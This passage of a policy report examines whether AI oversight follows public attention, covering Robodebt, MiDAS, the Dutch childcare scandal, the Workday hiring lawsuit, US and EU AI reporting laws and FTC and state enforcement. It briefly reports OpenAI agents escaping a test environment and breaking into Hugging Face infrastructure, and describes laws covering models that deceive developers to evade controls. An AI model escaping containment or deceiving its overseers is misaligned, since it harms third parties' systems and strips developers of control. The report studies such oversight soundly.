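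Early estimates put the number of victims at around 26,000 parents, but nearly 70,000 eventually applied for redress, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Each recognised parent is due at least €30,000, which implies a total of at least €1.2 billion, and officials were still working through claims for larger losses.

### How long it took

In the table below, an official action counts as effective only if it stopped the harmful method, so an ombudsman's report does not count if the agency kept using the method afterwards.

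| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Simple automated rule | Simple automated rules | Machine-learning risk model feeding a harsh rule that people applied |
| Launch | Early 2015 (pilot) | October 2013 | 2013 (model); the rule was older |
| First warnings or complaints | Late 2014, from government lawyers | By April 2015, in a federal lawsuit | 2014, from parents |
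| First major coverage | December 2016 | Spring and summer 2015 | September 2018 |
| First effective official action | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 |
| Launch to coverage | Almost 2 years | About 1½ years | About 5 years |
| Coverage to action | Almost 3 years | A few months | About 1 year |

The last two rows measure different failures. Few people outside the agency understood what was going on before the coverage, but officials could hardly avoid knowing afterward, so the later delay was time they spent deciding what to do or avoiding the decision. Nearly all of Michigan's delay came before the coverage. Most of Australia's came after it, and counting from the launch date understates that share, because the pilot was small and the mass mailings began only a few months before the coverage. Most of the people Robodebt harmed probably received their bills while the scheme was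 in the news.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday's software handles job applications for other companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, and other applicants have joined the suit. They say its AI tools disadvantage people who are Black, female, disabled or over 40. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers (BIN 1340, a Dayton radio station, September 2026). Law and the Workplace (2025) reports Workday's figure of 1.1 billion rejected applications over the period in dispute.

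Those counts of applications and rejections don't measure how many rejections were wrong. They do help in judging one piece of the evidence, Mobley's run of more than 100 rejections. If each application had an independent 7.6% chance of an offer, the average rate, about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row by chance, or about 370 in a million people who each applied 100 times. A long run of rejections is a reason to examine the software, but the plaintiffs need much more evidence to win.

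The plaintiffs argue that the bias arises because Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing staff. If a company has mostly hired people under 40, a tool might learn to prefer applicants who resemble them. Workday disputes this, saying in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its technology looks only at qualifications and makes no hiring decisions. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to extract the skills in a job advertisement and in an application, and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low.

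Judge Rita Lin has ruled only on what the plaintiffs may try to prove. She dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, leaving the claim of disparate impact, which is that a seemingly neutral practice falls harder on a protected group. She also rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, as the law firm Akin Gump (2026) explains, but found it plausible that the company acts as the employers' agent, since they may have delegated to it the task of rejecting and advancing candidates. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), she allowed applicants over 40 to be notified of the age claim so that they could join, a step that requires little more than a plausible claim. Workday had warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. She replied that if the plaintiffs had alleged widespread discrimination, that was no reason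 to withhold notice.

More than 15,000 people have since joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse the wider class action that the plaintiffs had requested in September. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports the company's argument that there is no evidence its AI features scored the great majority of the 15,000, because each employer chooses whether to switch those features on. In the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 employers had switched them on and nearly 500 had not, and applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from both groups.

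If that is right, many of the rejections had nothing to do with the disputed tools, and the 356 million applications are an upper limit on exposure that is probably far too high. But the comparison is too coarse to show that the tools did no harm. If one of them cut an older applicant's chance of an offer from 8% to 6%, nearly everybody on both lists would still report rejection or silence. Detecting that difference would require outcomes for thousands of applicants, broken down by age. Workday says the data it handed over contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation.

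The possible harm ranges from none to very large. Suppose, for illustration, that employers ran a tenth of the 356 million applications through a disputed feature, that a third of those came from people over 40, and that the feature lowered their chance of an offer by one percentage point. They would have lost about 119,000 offers in a year. Most of those jobs would have gone to someone else, so the harm would be more an unfair distribution of work than a loss of it, which makes it even harder to estimate in dollars.

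Lin will hear both of Workday's motions on 9 March 2027. Regardless of the facts, the age claim could also fail if federal law lets only employees, not job applicants, sue over disparate impact by age. Lin has ruled that applicants can sue, but two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they cannot. In July 2026, she refused to let Workday take the question to the appeals court for her region early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The case is nearly four years old and still has no finding either way.

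### What kept the harm quiet

Most victims of the three government schemes knew something had happened to them, because they had a letter demanding money, often thousands of dollars or euros. But they usually couldn't tell that the demand was legally wrong, or that thousands of other people had received one just like it.

The agencies also left it to the people they accused to find the errors. Robodebt covered supposed overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, so in 2016 a person might need payslips from a casual job held six years before. If they had lost the payslips, or their employer had closed, the agency used the averaged figure. Community Legal Centres Australia adds that some people were too ill, distressed or disadvantaged to answer the letters. In Michigan, the agency could treat a failure to reply as guilt.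 Dutch parents who asked to see why they were under suspicion received files with many pages blacked out. In each country, the agency could make an accusation at almost no cost, while the accused had to spend days or weeks answering it. Someone might well pay a false debt of a few hundred dollars to avoid that work, and the agency would record the debt as correctly recovered.

Australians could appeal to a tribunal, whose members repeatedly ruled that averaging did not prove a debt, but these rulings did little for anyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the agency did not appeal its losses to the level where a ruling would have become public, so the next person had to argue the same point again. Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed publishing first-level decisions that raise significant points of law.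 It also wanted the agency to alert senior officials to such cases, and a public body to have the power to audit automated decisions.

The victims were unemployed people, students and low-paid parents, and many of the Dutch victims came from immigrant families. Such people have little influence over ministers, and the schemes had labelled them as cheats. A politician who expects voters to side with the taxpayer against the claimant has little to fear from a story about claimants who say they are innocent. A government summary of the Royal Commission's report, released by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, records evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule, although ministers had given a different impression over the years.

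Rejected job applicants are less able to notice a problem than any of these people. An ordinary rejection reveals as little as iTutorGroup's did, and it involves no sum of money to dispute. Although one set of payslips could prove a Robodebt bill wrong, no single applicant's records could prove the case against Workday. Many applicants don't know that an employer used AI, which experts say partly explains why there are few lawsuits over hiring software, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

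### Three cases that somebody noticed

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch scandal show that delays of two to six years happen, but not how often, because the sample includes only failures that became public. It leaves out faulty systems that nobody has detected, whose delays are still growing, and those that staff fixed within a fortnight, which rarely lead to public inquiries. Averaging the three delays therefore wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the typical delay. All three were also government schemes, subject to parliaments, ombudsmen and appeal tribunals. Private companies face fewer of these checks, which might mean longer delays, though they also have customers who can leave and competitors with a reason to expose them.

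The cases support the idea that oversight follows visibility less well than they first appear to. The idea fits Michigan, where the agency stopped making findings by computer alone within months of bad publicity, but it fits Australia badly. By January 2017, an agency that depends on complaints to find its cases, as many regulators do, would have had plenty. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, spends 40 pages of its report on how the department responded to what it calls "the media storm". The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017. The scheme then went through further versions under new names, as Services Australia now acknowledges. Although everyone who needed to know about the harm had been told, the government kept averaging incomes for almost three more years, until a court was about to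 make it stop.

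## Where do AI laws and public institutes direct scrutiny?

Compulsory reporting would have done little about Robodebt once it was in the news, but it could expose other harmful systems sooner. Legislators have written several reporting duties for AI. Some apply to companies that train the most capable models, and others to organisations that use software to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The two sets of duties differ a good deal in what counts as a reportable harm and how soon they apply.

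### Laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the laws share a template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from January 2027. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* reports that the governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, and describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set.

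The scope of these laws depends on how they define models, developers and risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenues above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

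Developers must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

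Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to its emergency management agency and attorney general. California gives them 15 days to notify its Office of Emergency Services. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The public will see little of these reports. The Illinois General Assembly exempted them from freedom-of-information requests and asked only for anonymised totals, starting in 2029. California's anonymised summaries start in 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025).

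Officials also hear about some hazards before anyone is hurt. Large developers must send California a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have found in using their own models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that SB 53 requires companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither requirement obliges them to meet a particular safety standard. Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit from 2028, but the auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own procedures, not whether the model is safe. A law also has to be implemented before it leads to scrutiny, and in November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) was still discussing choices that California had to make about how to implement SB 53.

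The European Union regulates a wider group of models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine frontier policies, notes that the EU can designate smaller models too, and that its rules also cover societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Providers of these models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025.

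### Laws on consequential uses

The same EU law, the AI Act of 2024, sets separate rules for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing and decisions about public benefits. Providers must manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight. They must also report serious incidents to a national authority, including deaths and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider might therefore have to report a screening tool that unlawfully rejected older applicants, even though nobody was physically hurt. Most of these systems must also appear in a public register.

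These rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for most of the uses above. The EU has since reportedly settled on December 2027. If so, the Act's duties on the most powerful models will have applied for more than two years before its duties on hiring and credit software take effect.

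Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed, came closest to an American equivalent. It covered both AI developers and organisations using AI for decisions on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. A company that discovered its system had discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, and in October 2026 Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described an ongoing court fight over it.

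Narrower rules have been easier to enact. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that screen candidates with automated tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. A Minnesota law due to take effect in August 2026 bars health insurers from using AI to deny care unless a relevant doctor reviews the decision. Since November 2025, New York State has required many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

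| Law | Who has duties | What they must report | To whom, and how fast | Are reports public? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Anonymised yearly summary | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | New state oversight office, 72 hours | Not individually | January 2027 |
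| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Emergency agency and attorney general, 72 hours | Anonymised yearly summary | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU systemic-risk rules | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | Serious incidents | AI Office, deadline depends on severity | No duty to publish | August 2025 |
| EU high-risk rules | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental-rights law | National authority, usually 15 days | Public register of systems, not of incidents | Planned for August 2026; reportedly December 2027 |
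| Colorado's 2024 law, as passed | Developers and deployers | Discrimination they discover | Attorney general, 90 days | No | February 2026, then June 2026; in dispute |
| New York City hiring law | Employers using screening tools | No incidents, but a yearly bias audit | Published by the employer | Audit summary is public | 2023 |

### Which known harms would count?

The American frontier laws would not cover Robodebt, even though it wrongly raised debts worth more than US$1 billion, the size of loss those laws define as catastrophic. The calculation needed no frontier model, and hundreds of thousands of separate bills are hard to describe as a single incident. The EU's high-risk rules cover benefits decisions, but the AI Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. On that reading, the Act would exclude Robodebt and MiDAS but probably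 cover the Dutch risk model, which used machine learning.

A frontier law can cover a company without covering most of the harm it does. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots gave millions of harmful replies to Americans in conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2025. OpenAI, whose chatbot accounts for much of that use, is a large frontier developer. But one user's death is far below the threshold of 50 people, and a chatbot that gives terrible advice in an ordinary conversation has not clearly escaped anyone's control. OpenAI could probably receive evidence of many such cases without having to report them to California.

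Even the best-known AI incident of 2026 may not meet any of the four definitions. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident, and mentions recent assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. Nobody was reported killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception might apply, but lawyers could argue about whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI and whether the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

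The frontier laws use definitions built around mass casualties, which leave out a famous break-in. That fits fear of catastrophe much better than the idea that the laws simply follow publicity. The computing threshold also keeps the number of companies small, and Illinois will charge large developers the cost of running its law, which would be much harder to arrange with thousands of employers.

However, the threshold is a rough guide to danger. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a threshold that covers too many models would burden relatively harmless ones.

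The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has published two compatible arguments. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters just as much, and that frontier developers cannot be expected to do it alone. The table suggests that legislators have so far found it easier to act on the first argument.

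### Why did the rules on uses slip?

One possible reason is that hardly anyone was paying attention to them. Another is business opposition, which clearly explains part of the difference but can't explain all of it, because businesses fought the frontier laws too. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) reports that the Software & Information Industry Association called California's bill overly prescriptive and burdensome. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act.

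That opposition helped defeat or weaken bills. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a tougher frontier AI bill, in 2024 after heavy industry criticism. CSIS reports that legislators in New York and California each included compulsory outside evaluation in their next bills, then removed it. It found that, overall, the heaviest proposals failed, while those resembling what the companies already did became law. SB 1047 was probably the most publicised state AI bill of its year, but it still failed. A bill's cost to the industry seems to be a better predictor of its fate than how well known its subject is.

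The EU offers a closer comparison, because its rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems are in one law and faced some of the same opponents. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies asked the Commission to pause both sets of rules for two years. The rules for general-purpose models went ahead the following month, and only the high-risk rules were delayed. By then the Commission had finished a code of practice on how model providers could comply. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and they had to work for products as different as exam software and credit scores. The late standards therefore help explain why only the high-risk rules were delayed, which lobbying alone doesn't, although companies that dislike a rule have little reason to hurry its standards along.

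*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* says Colorado legislators postponed the state's AI law because of its costs and confusing provisions. Thierer opposes such laws, but Governor Jared Polis, who signed this one, also warned that it would create a complex compliance regime and asked Congress to override state AI laws. The Colorado law would have reached many ordinary employers, lenders and landlords, whereas California's SB 53 binds a handful of companies, several of which already published safety plans.

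So opposition and the practical difficulty of writing the rules explain the delays better than low public attention does. Low attention may still have helped the opponents, because someone rejected by a screening tool in 2027 will not know that a postponed law might have required a report about it. That person is unlikely to have written to a legislator in 2025. Isolating that effect would require two laws that cost businesses about the same but attract different amounts of public attention. The frontier laws and the laws on uses differ in both cost and attention.

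### Older laws and newer bills

Comparing only AI laws makes obscure systems look less regulated than they are. The EEOC pursued iTutorGroup under a 1967 law that bans age discrimination in employment. American lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for a refusal, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions made solely by computer when they seriously affect someone. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply product liability rules that treat software as a product, so people injured by a defective program can claim compensation without proving negligence.

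Such laws also exist outside rich countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) describes an Ethiopian data protection law that requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions and lets people ask for a human to intervene. Kyrgyzstan's Digital Code lets people object to an automated decision and appeal to a regulator or a court.

By contrast, hardly any general law addresses the catastrophic risks in SB 53 before harm occurs. Murder is illegal, but no older statute required a software company to assess whether its product could help someone build a biological weapon. New frontier laws may therefore fill a larger legal gap, even if everyday systems cause more harm in total.

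A weakness of older laws is that most make harmful conduct illegal without requiring anyone to report it. Robodebt was already illegal, but its victims had no easy way to find that out. Data protection law shows that a broad reporting duty is possible. In the EU, even an obscure organisation must normally report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours. But a model that scores people unfairly usually triggers no such report if no data is lost or leaked.

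State legislators are also trying to regulate low-profile uses of AI. In March 2026 the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, described 726 pending state AI bills. One in Minnesota would ban businesses from using certain consumer data to set individual prices with AI. One in Hawaii would make deployers test for discrimination before and after launch and keep records. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which opposes such mandates, treats algorithmic pricing as the best-known of several areas where a patchwork of state laws is spreading.

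Most bills never become law, so the number introduced is weak evidence of scrutiny. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 state AI bills signed by mid-September 2025, about a fifth of those active that year. That count includes none of the three frontier laws, which governors signed later. American states have therefore passed far more laws about other AI matters than about frontier models. But many AI statutes deal with visible problems such as deepfakes, and some only set up a committee. Counting laws also gives a statute that nobody enforces the same weight as one that a staffed office enforces.

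The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that a draft bill in Congress closely follows the three frontier laws and would override some state rules. If Congress adopted the frontier rules and broadly overrode state AI laws, the country would keep rules for a few developers but lose many of the rules for everyone else. A narrow override would not have this effect.

### A survey of 135 countries

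Adams and colleagues tried to measure how governments deal with AI worldwide. Researchers in 135 countries answered questionnaires about laws, policies and government programmes between November 2023 and September 2025, and reviewers checked the answers. The team collected 68,138 data points and gave each country a score out of 100, with an average of about 35. AI policy makes up 60% of the score, civil society's involvement 10%, and background conditions such as the rule of law 30%. A country loses points if there is credible evidence that its government has used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to human rights.

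Some 58% of countries had a law or policy on AI transparency, but only 18% required officials to disclose the algorithms the government uses, the lowest figure for any of the 17 policy topics. Rules for buying AI fairly and accountably were second lowest, at 26%. Both topics concern government systems like Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch risk model.

We also can't assume that countries implement their policies. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a country had a policy on a topic. Training courses and workshops were the most common activity, found in 70 countries, while only 28 had set up an independent oversight body.

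Adams and colleagues also argue that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and neglect harm to people. About 30 countries gained a policy on AI safety and security between the first and second editions of the index, and much of this policy concerns reliability and protection against misuse. Only 36% of countries had a policy on violence and misinformation spread with AI. These figures only partly support the argument, because reliability rules can protect benefit claimants from a faulty system as well as users of a frontier model, and the index doesn't separate the two.

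The index measures what governments have adopted, not how much harm AI systems do or how well known they are. The researchers generally looked for AI policies, and in at least some areas counted a general law only if there was evidence that somebody had applied it to AI, so the results probably understate the protection that older laws give. For EU countries, the index tends to overstate current protection. The AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76 cases worldwide in which a topic gained binding rules between the two editions. Its requirements for human oversight and impact assessments mostly concern high-risk systems, so where the delay applies, some of that protection will not take effect until December 2027.

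Visibility affects even the penalty for misuse. The researchers found credible evidence of unacceptable government uses of AI in 35 countries, more than half of them involving mass biometric surveillance. They acknowledge that open countries may look worse because their misuse is easier to document.

### What do the AI institutes examine?

Since 2023 several governments have created public institutes to study AI safety. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue that these institutes have no mandate to monitor AI after deployment or to measure its effects on the people it scores and serves, but they cite none of the institutes' founding documents for this claim. They describe staffs of a few dozen people and average budgets of about $10 million. Both authors work with Eticas, which audits AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits.

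The claim is too strong as stated. When the British government announced its institute in November 2023, it promised to test frontier models before and after release, including for social harms such as bias. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. But the institute's staff have since surveyed British adults about relying on AI for emotional support, an everyday use. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, after their release. The AI Office, the EU's member of the international network of institutes, has legal powers over models already on the market and received OpenAI's report about Hugging Face.

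A narrower version of the claim holds up well. All of those examples concern general-purpose models or the people who chat with them, rather than an official going to a bank, an employer or a welfare agency to check how its system treats people. CAISI's main agreements are with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and CSIS describes their purpose as assessing capabilities and national security implications before release. An institute with a few dozen staff could not inspect thousands of deployers, and in many rich countries that job belongs to other bodies, such as data protection and equality regulators.

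Galdon Clavell and Magaard make a more serious point about countries where those other bodies are weak or absent. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits or assessments of AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. Some audits are never published, so the number officials have commissioned must be higher.

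In one of the unpublished audits, Eticas examined a Latin American government's model that scored 3.9 million children on their risk of having their rights violated. Eticas found that the model instead predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separates children from their families, a target the developers picked because it was the easiest to predict. The model's headline score was 0.94, which means that 94% of the time it ranked a randomly chosen child who was later separated above a randomly chosen child who wasn't, but it still missed about a quarter of the children who were separated.

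False alarms would be far more common. About 3 in 1,000 children were separated, and the system suggested alerts for the 5% with the highest scores. If it ran on all 3.9 million children, it would flag 195,000. About 11,700 children would be separated, and the system would have flagged roughly 8,500 of them. More than 95% of the flagged children would never be separated, though some may well have needed help. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had left that age group out of both training and testing.

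Eticas delivered the audit in March 2020 at the request of the international institution that had paid for the system. Neither that institution nor the government has published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume that the model is still scoring children and do not know whether anyone adopted their recommendations.

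## Whom do enforcers pursue over AI?

Laws and mandates set out what officials may examine, but officials choose which companies to pursue, so their choices are a more direct test of whether oversight follows visibility. Few of the defendants in the AI cases that the US Federal Trade Commission has brought since September 2024 are household names. If officials chose companies for their fame, most defendants would be companies like OpenAI and Google.

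### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2024 it announced a crackdown on deceptive AI claims and schemes. The FTC's list of its AI work, together with its press releases, yields at least 13 cases between then and November 2026. (One of them, FBA Machine, dates from June 2024, but the agency made it part of the crackdown.)

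| What the FTC alleged | Targets | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| False promises of income from businesses sold with talk of AI | Air AI, Ascend Ecom, Click Profit, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine, Growth Cave | 6 |
| False or unsupported claims about what an AI product could do | accessiBe, Cox Media Group (with two other firms), DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado | 6 |
| Supplying an AI tool that wrote deceptive reviews | Rytr | 1 |

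Twelve of the 13 cases concern what a company told its customers. The exception is Rytr, whose tool wrote product reviews containing details its users had not supplied. The FTC alleged that some subscribers used the tool to produce tens of thousands of reviews. Two of the agency's five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the 2024 settlement. Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the agency set aside the Rytr order in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

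Marketing claims are easy to check. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (Law360, 2025) reports that independent testing on general-purpose content found it was 53% accurate. Random guessing would score 50% on an even mix of human and AI text. The advertised and tested figures made up most of the FTC's case. The agency did not need to find out how many people's writing the detector had wrongly flagged as AI-written, which would have been the measure of harm.

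IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that it described as free of gender and racial bias. This case comes closer to the harms that people worry about, but the FTC still challenged the company's claim. It could win by showing that IntelliVision lacked good evidence for the claim, without finding anyone the software had misidentified. If a competitor had sold equally biased software without claiming it was unbiased, the FTC would have had no such claim to challenge.

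The six business schemes did serious financial damage. The FTC alleged that consumers lost over $15 million to FBA Machine, at least $25 million to Ascend Ecom and at least $14 million to Click Profit. Ascend charged people tens of thousands of dollars to open online shops and made them spend tens of thousands more on stock. If each victim lost $50,000, a $25 million loss would mean 500 victims, all of whom would know that they had lost money and to whom.

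In these six cases, therefore, officials acted on real harm by little-known firms. The cases reveal less about how officials oversee AI, because the AI was mostly a sales pitch. PPC Land quotes the FTC as saying that Click Profit promised "guaranteed passive income using cutting-edge AI technology". Customers would have lost as much if the pitch had not mentioned technology. Customers may also recover little. A court order against Air AI and its owners included an $18 million judgment, but CFO Dive reports that the operators will pay $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest.

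None of the 13 targets is a frontier developer. The best known is probably Cox Media Group, a broadcaster. It and two other firms paid $930,000 over an AI marketing service called "Active Listening", the FTC (2026) announced in August. DoNotPay, which paid $193,000, had attracted some press by advertising "the world's first robot lawyer". The fame of AI itself may still have influenced the choice of targets. The FTC said in 2024 that firms had "seized on the hype surrounding AI". An ordinary scam about online shops becomes part of an AI crackdown when its adverts mention AI, and the announcement gets more attention as a result.

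The FTC's inquiries look rather different from its cases. It has demanded information from companies that offer AI companions, and in October 2026 it subpoenaed two of the most famous AI companies amid growing public concern, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In January its head of consumer protection had said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules, as Data Privacy and Security Insider reported. The FTC can also ask about obscure systems, as it did in 2024 when it ordered eight companies to explain how they use personal data to set individual prices. A count of finished cases leaves out these inquiries, and one investigation of OpenAI could easily take more staff time than the cases against all six business schemes.

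### State attorneys general

In the US, state attorneys general enforce their states' own consumer protection and privacy laws. Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) covers 307 state actions between 2020 and April 2026, and classes 36 of them (12%) as AI, 203 as privacy and 68 as cybersecurity. Troutman is a law firm that advises companies facing such actions and advertises its data to them, so it has some interest in making enforcement look like a growing threat.

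Troutman calls AI the fastest-growing category, with 9 actions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 12 in the first four months of 2026. However, it counts guidance documents and public letters as actions, and these make up 8 of the 12 in 2026. In those four months, AI was the subject of two-thirds of the statements of priorities from state attorneys general (8 of 12) but only 15% of their investigations and lawsuits against particular targets (4 of 27).

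Troutman doesn't name the four targets, but it describes all of them as AI companies, and none as a bank, an employer or an insurer. Officials from 57 states and territories took part in the action against one of them, a chatbot provider. Thirty-six states took part in another action, which California led in mid-January, at the height of the uproar over Grok. These actions look much more like what we would expect if salience drove enforcement than the FTC's cases do, though four targets are too few to establish a trend.

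The subjects of the 36 AI actions point the same way. Troutman attached one or more labels to each:

| Subject | AI actions with this label (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Unfair or deceptive AI practices | 13 |
| Fraud, scams or manipulation using AI | 11 |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | 11 |
| Chatbots and consumer-facing assistants | 6 |
| Bias or discrimination | 4 |
| Automated decision-making | 3 |

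At most seven of the 36 actions concerned bias or automated decisions, and some of those may have been guidance. The true number of cases about such systems could be higher, because Troutman gives each action a single main category. For example, a lawsuit against a company for feeding customers' data into a scoring model might be listed under privacy.

The cybersecurity actions suggest that reporting duties help enforcers find cases. Troutman labels 47 of the 68 as data breaches, which state laws generally require companies to disclose. An attorney general can therefore learn of a breach even at a firm that no journalist has heard of. Troutman does not record how each investigation began, so the link between disclosure and enforcement is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

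The picture also depends on whether we count cases or dollars. Across all three categories, states collected $5.52 billion in 63 settlements. Twelve of these, mostly with two large technology companies and a credit reporting agency, made up 96% of the total. The median of the other 51 was $530,000. Big companies affect more people, so we would expect large penalties against them whether enforcement followed harm or fame.

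### Cases about discrimination

Some AI systems that get little public attention do end up in court. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reports 15 US civil actions alleging that an algorithm discriminated against a protected group, found by searching two legal databases, government websites and the wider web. The systems include tenant screening at SafeRent, claims processing at State Farm, mortgage decisions at Navy Federal Credit Union and risk scores used by New York's parole board. The 15 also include cases involving Workday and iTutorGroup.

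Federal agencies brought three of the cases, against Rite Aid, iTutorGroup and Meta. People who said the systems had harmed them, or groups representing them, brought at least seven of the others. The collection mixes lawsuits with complaints that campaigners sent to regulators, so it can't show what share of all enforcement comes from public agencies. It does show that regulators aren't the only ones overseeing these systems, and that private plaintiffs have sued insurers, lenders and landlords' suppliers that rarely feature in news about AI.

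The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's facial recognition wrongly identified shoppers as thieves, and that these errors were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers. The agency settled the case before its 2024 crackdown and barred Rite Aid from using the technology for five years. The FTC therefore has the legal power to act on what a system does to people, so its later preference for marketing cases reflects a choice as well as a limit in the law.

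Discrimination cases are hard to prove. A common first check in employment, the four-fifths rule, compares how often a test selects people from different groups. If an employer's software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7, below the warning level of 0.8. The ratio is easy to calculate from both rates, but Chien and colleagues explain that companies often keep the relevant records private and that many never record applicants' race. Plaintiffs who prove a gap may still lose, because the employer can argue that it needs the test. The plaintiffs may then have to show that a less discriminatory model would have worked as well.

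A successful case may also bring in little money. The US Justice Department's settlement with Meta over housing adverts included a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. Meta also had to change how it delivered the adverts, which probably mattered much more to the people affected. But an office that measured itself by the penalties it collected would have done better to pursue other cases.

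### What happens after an incident

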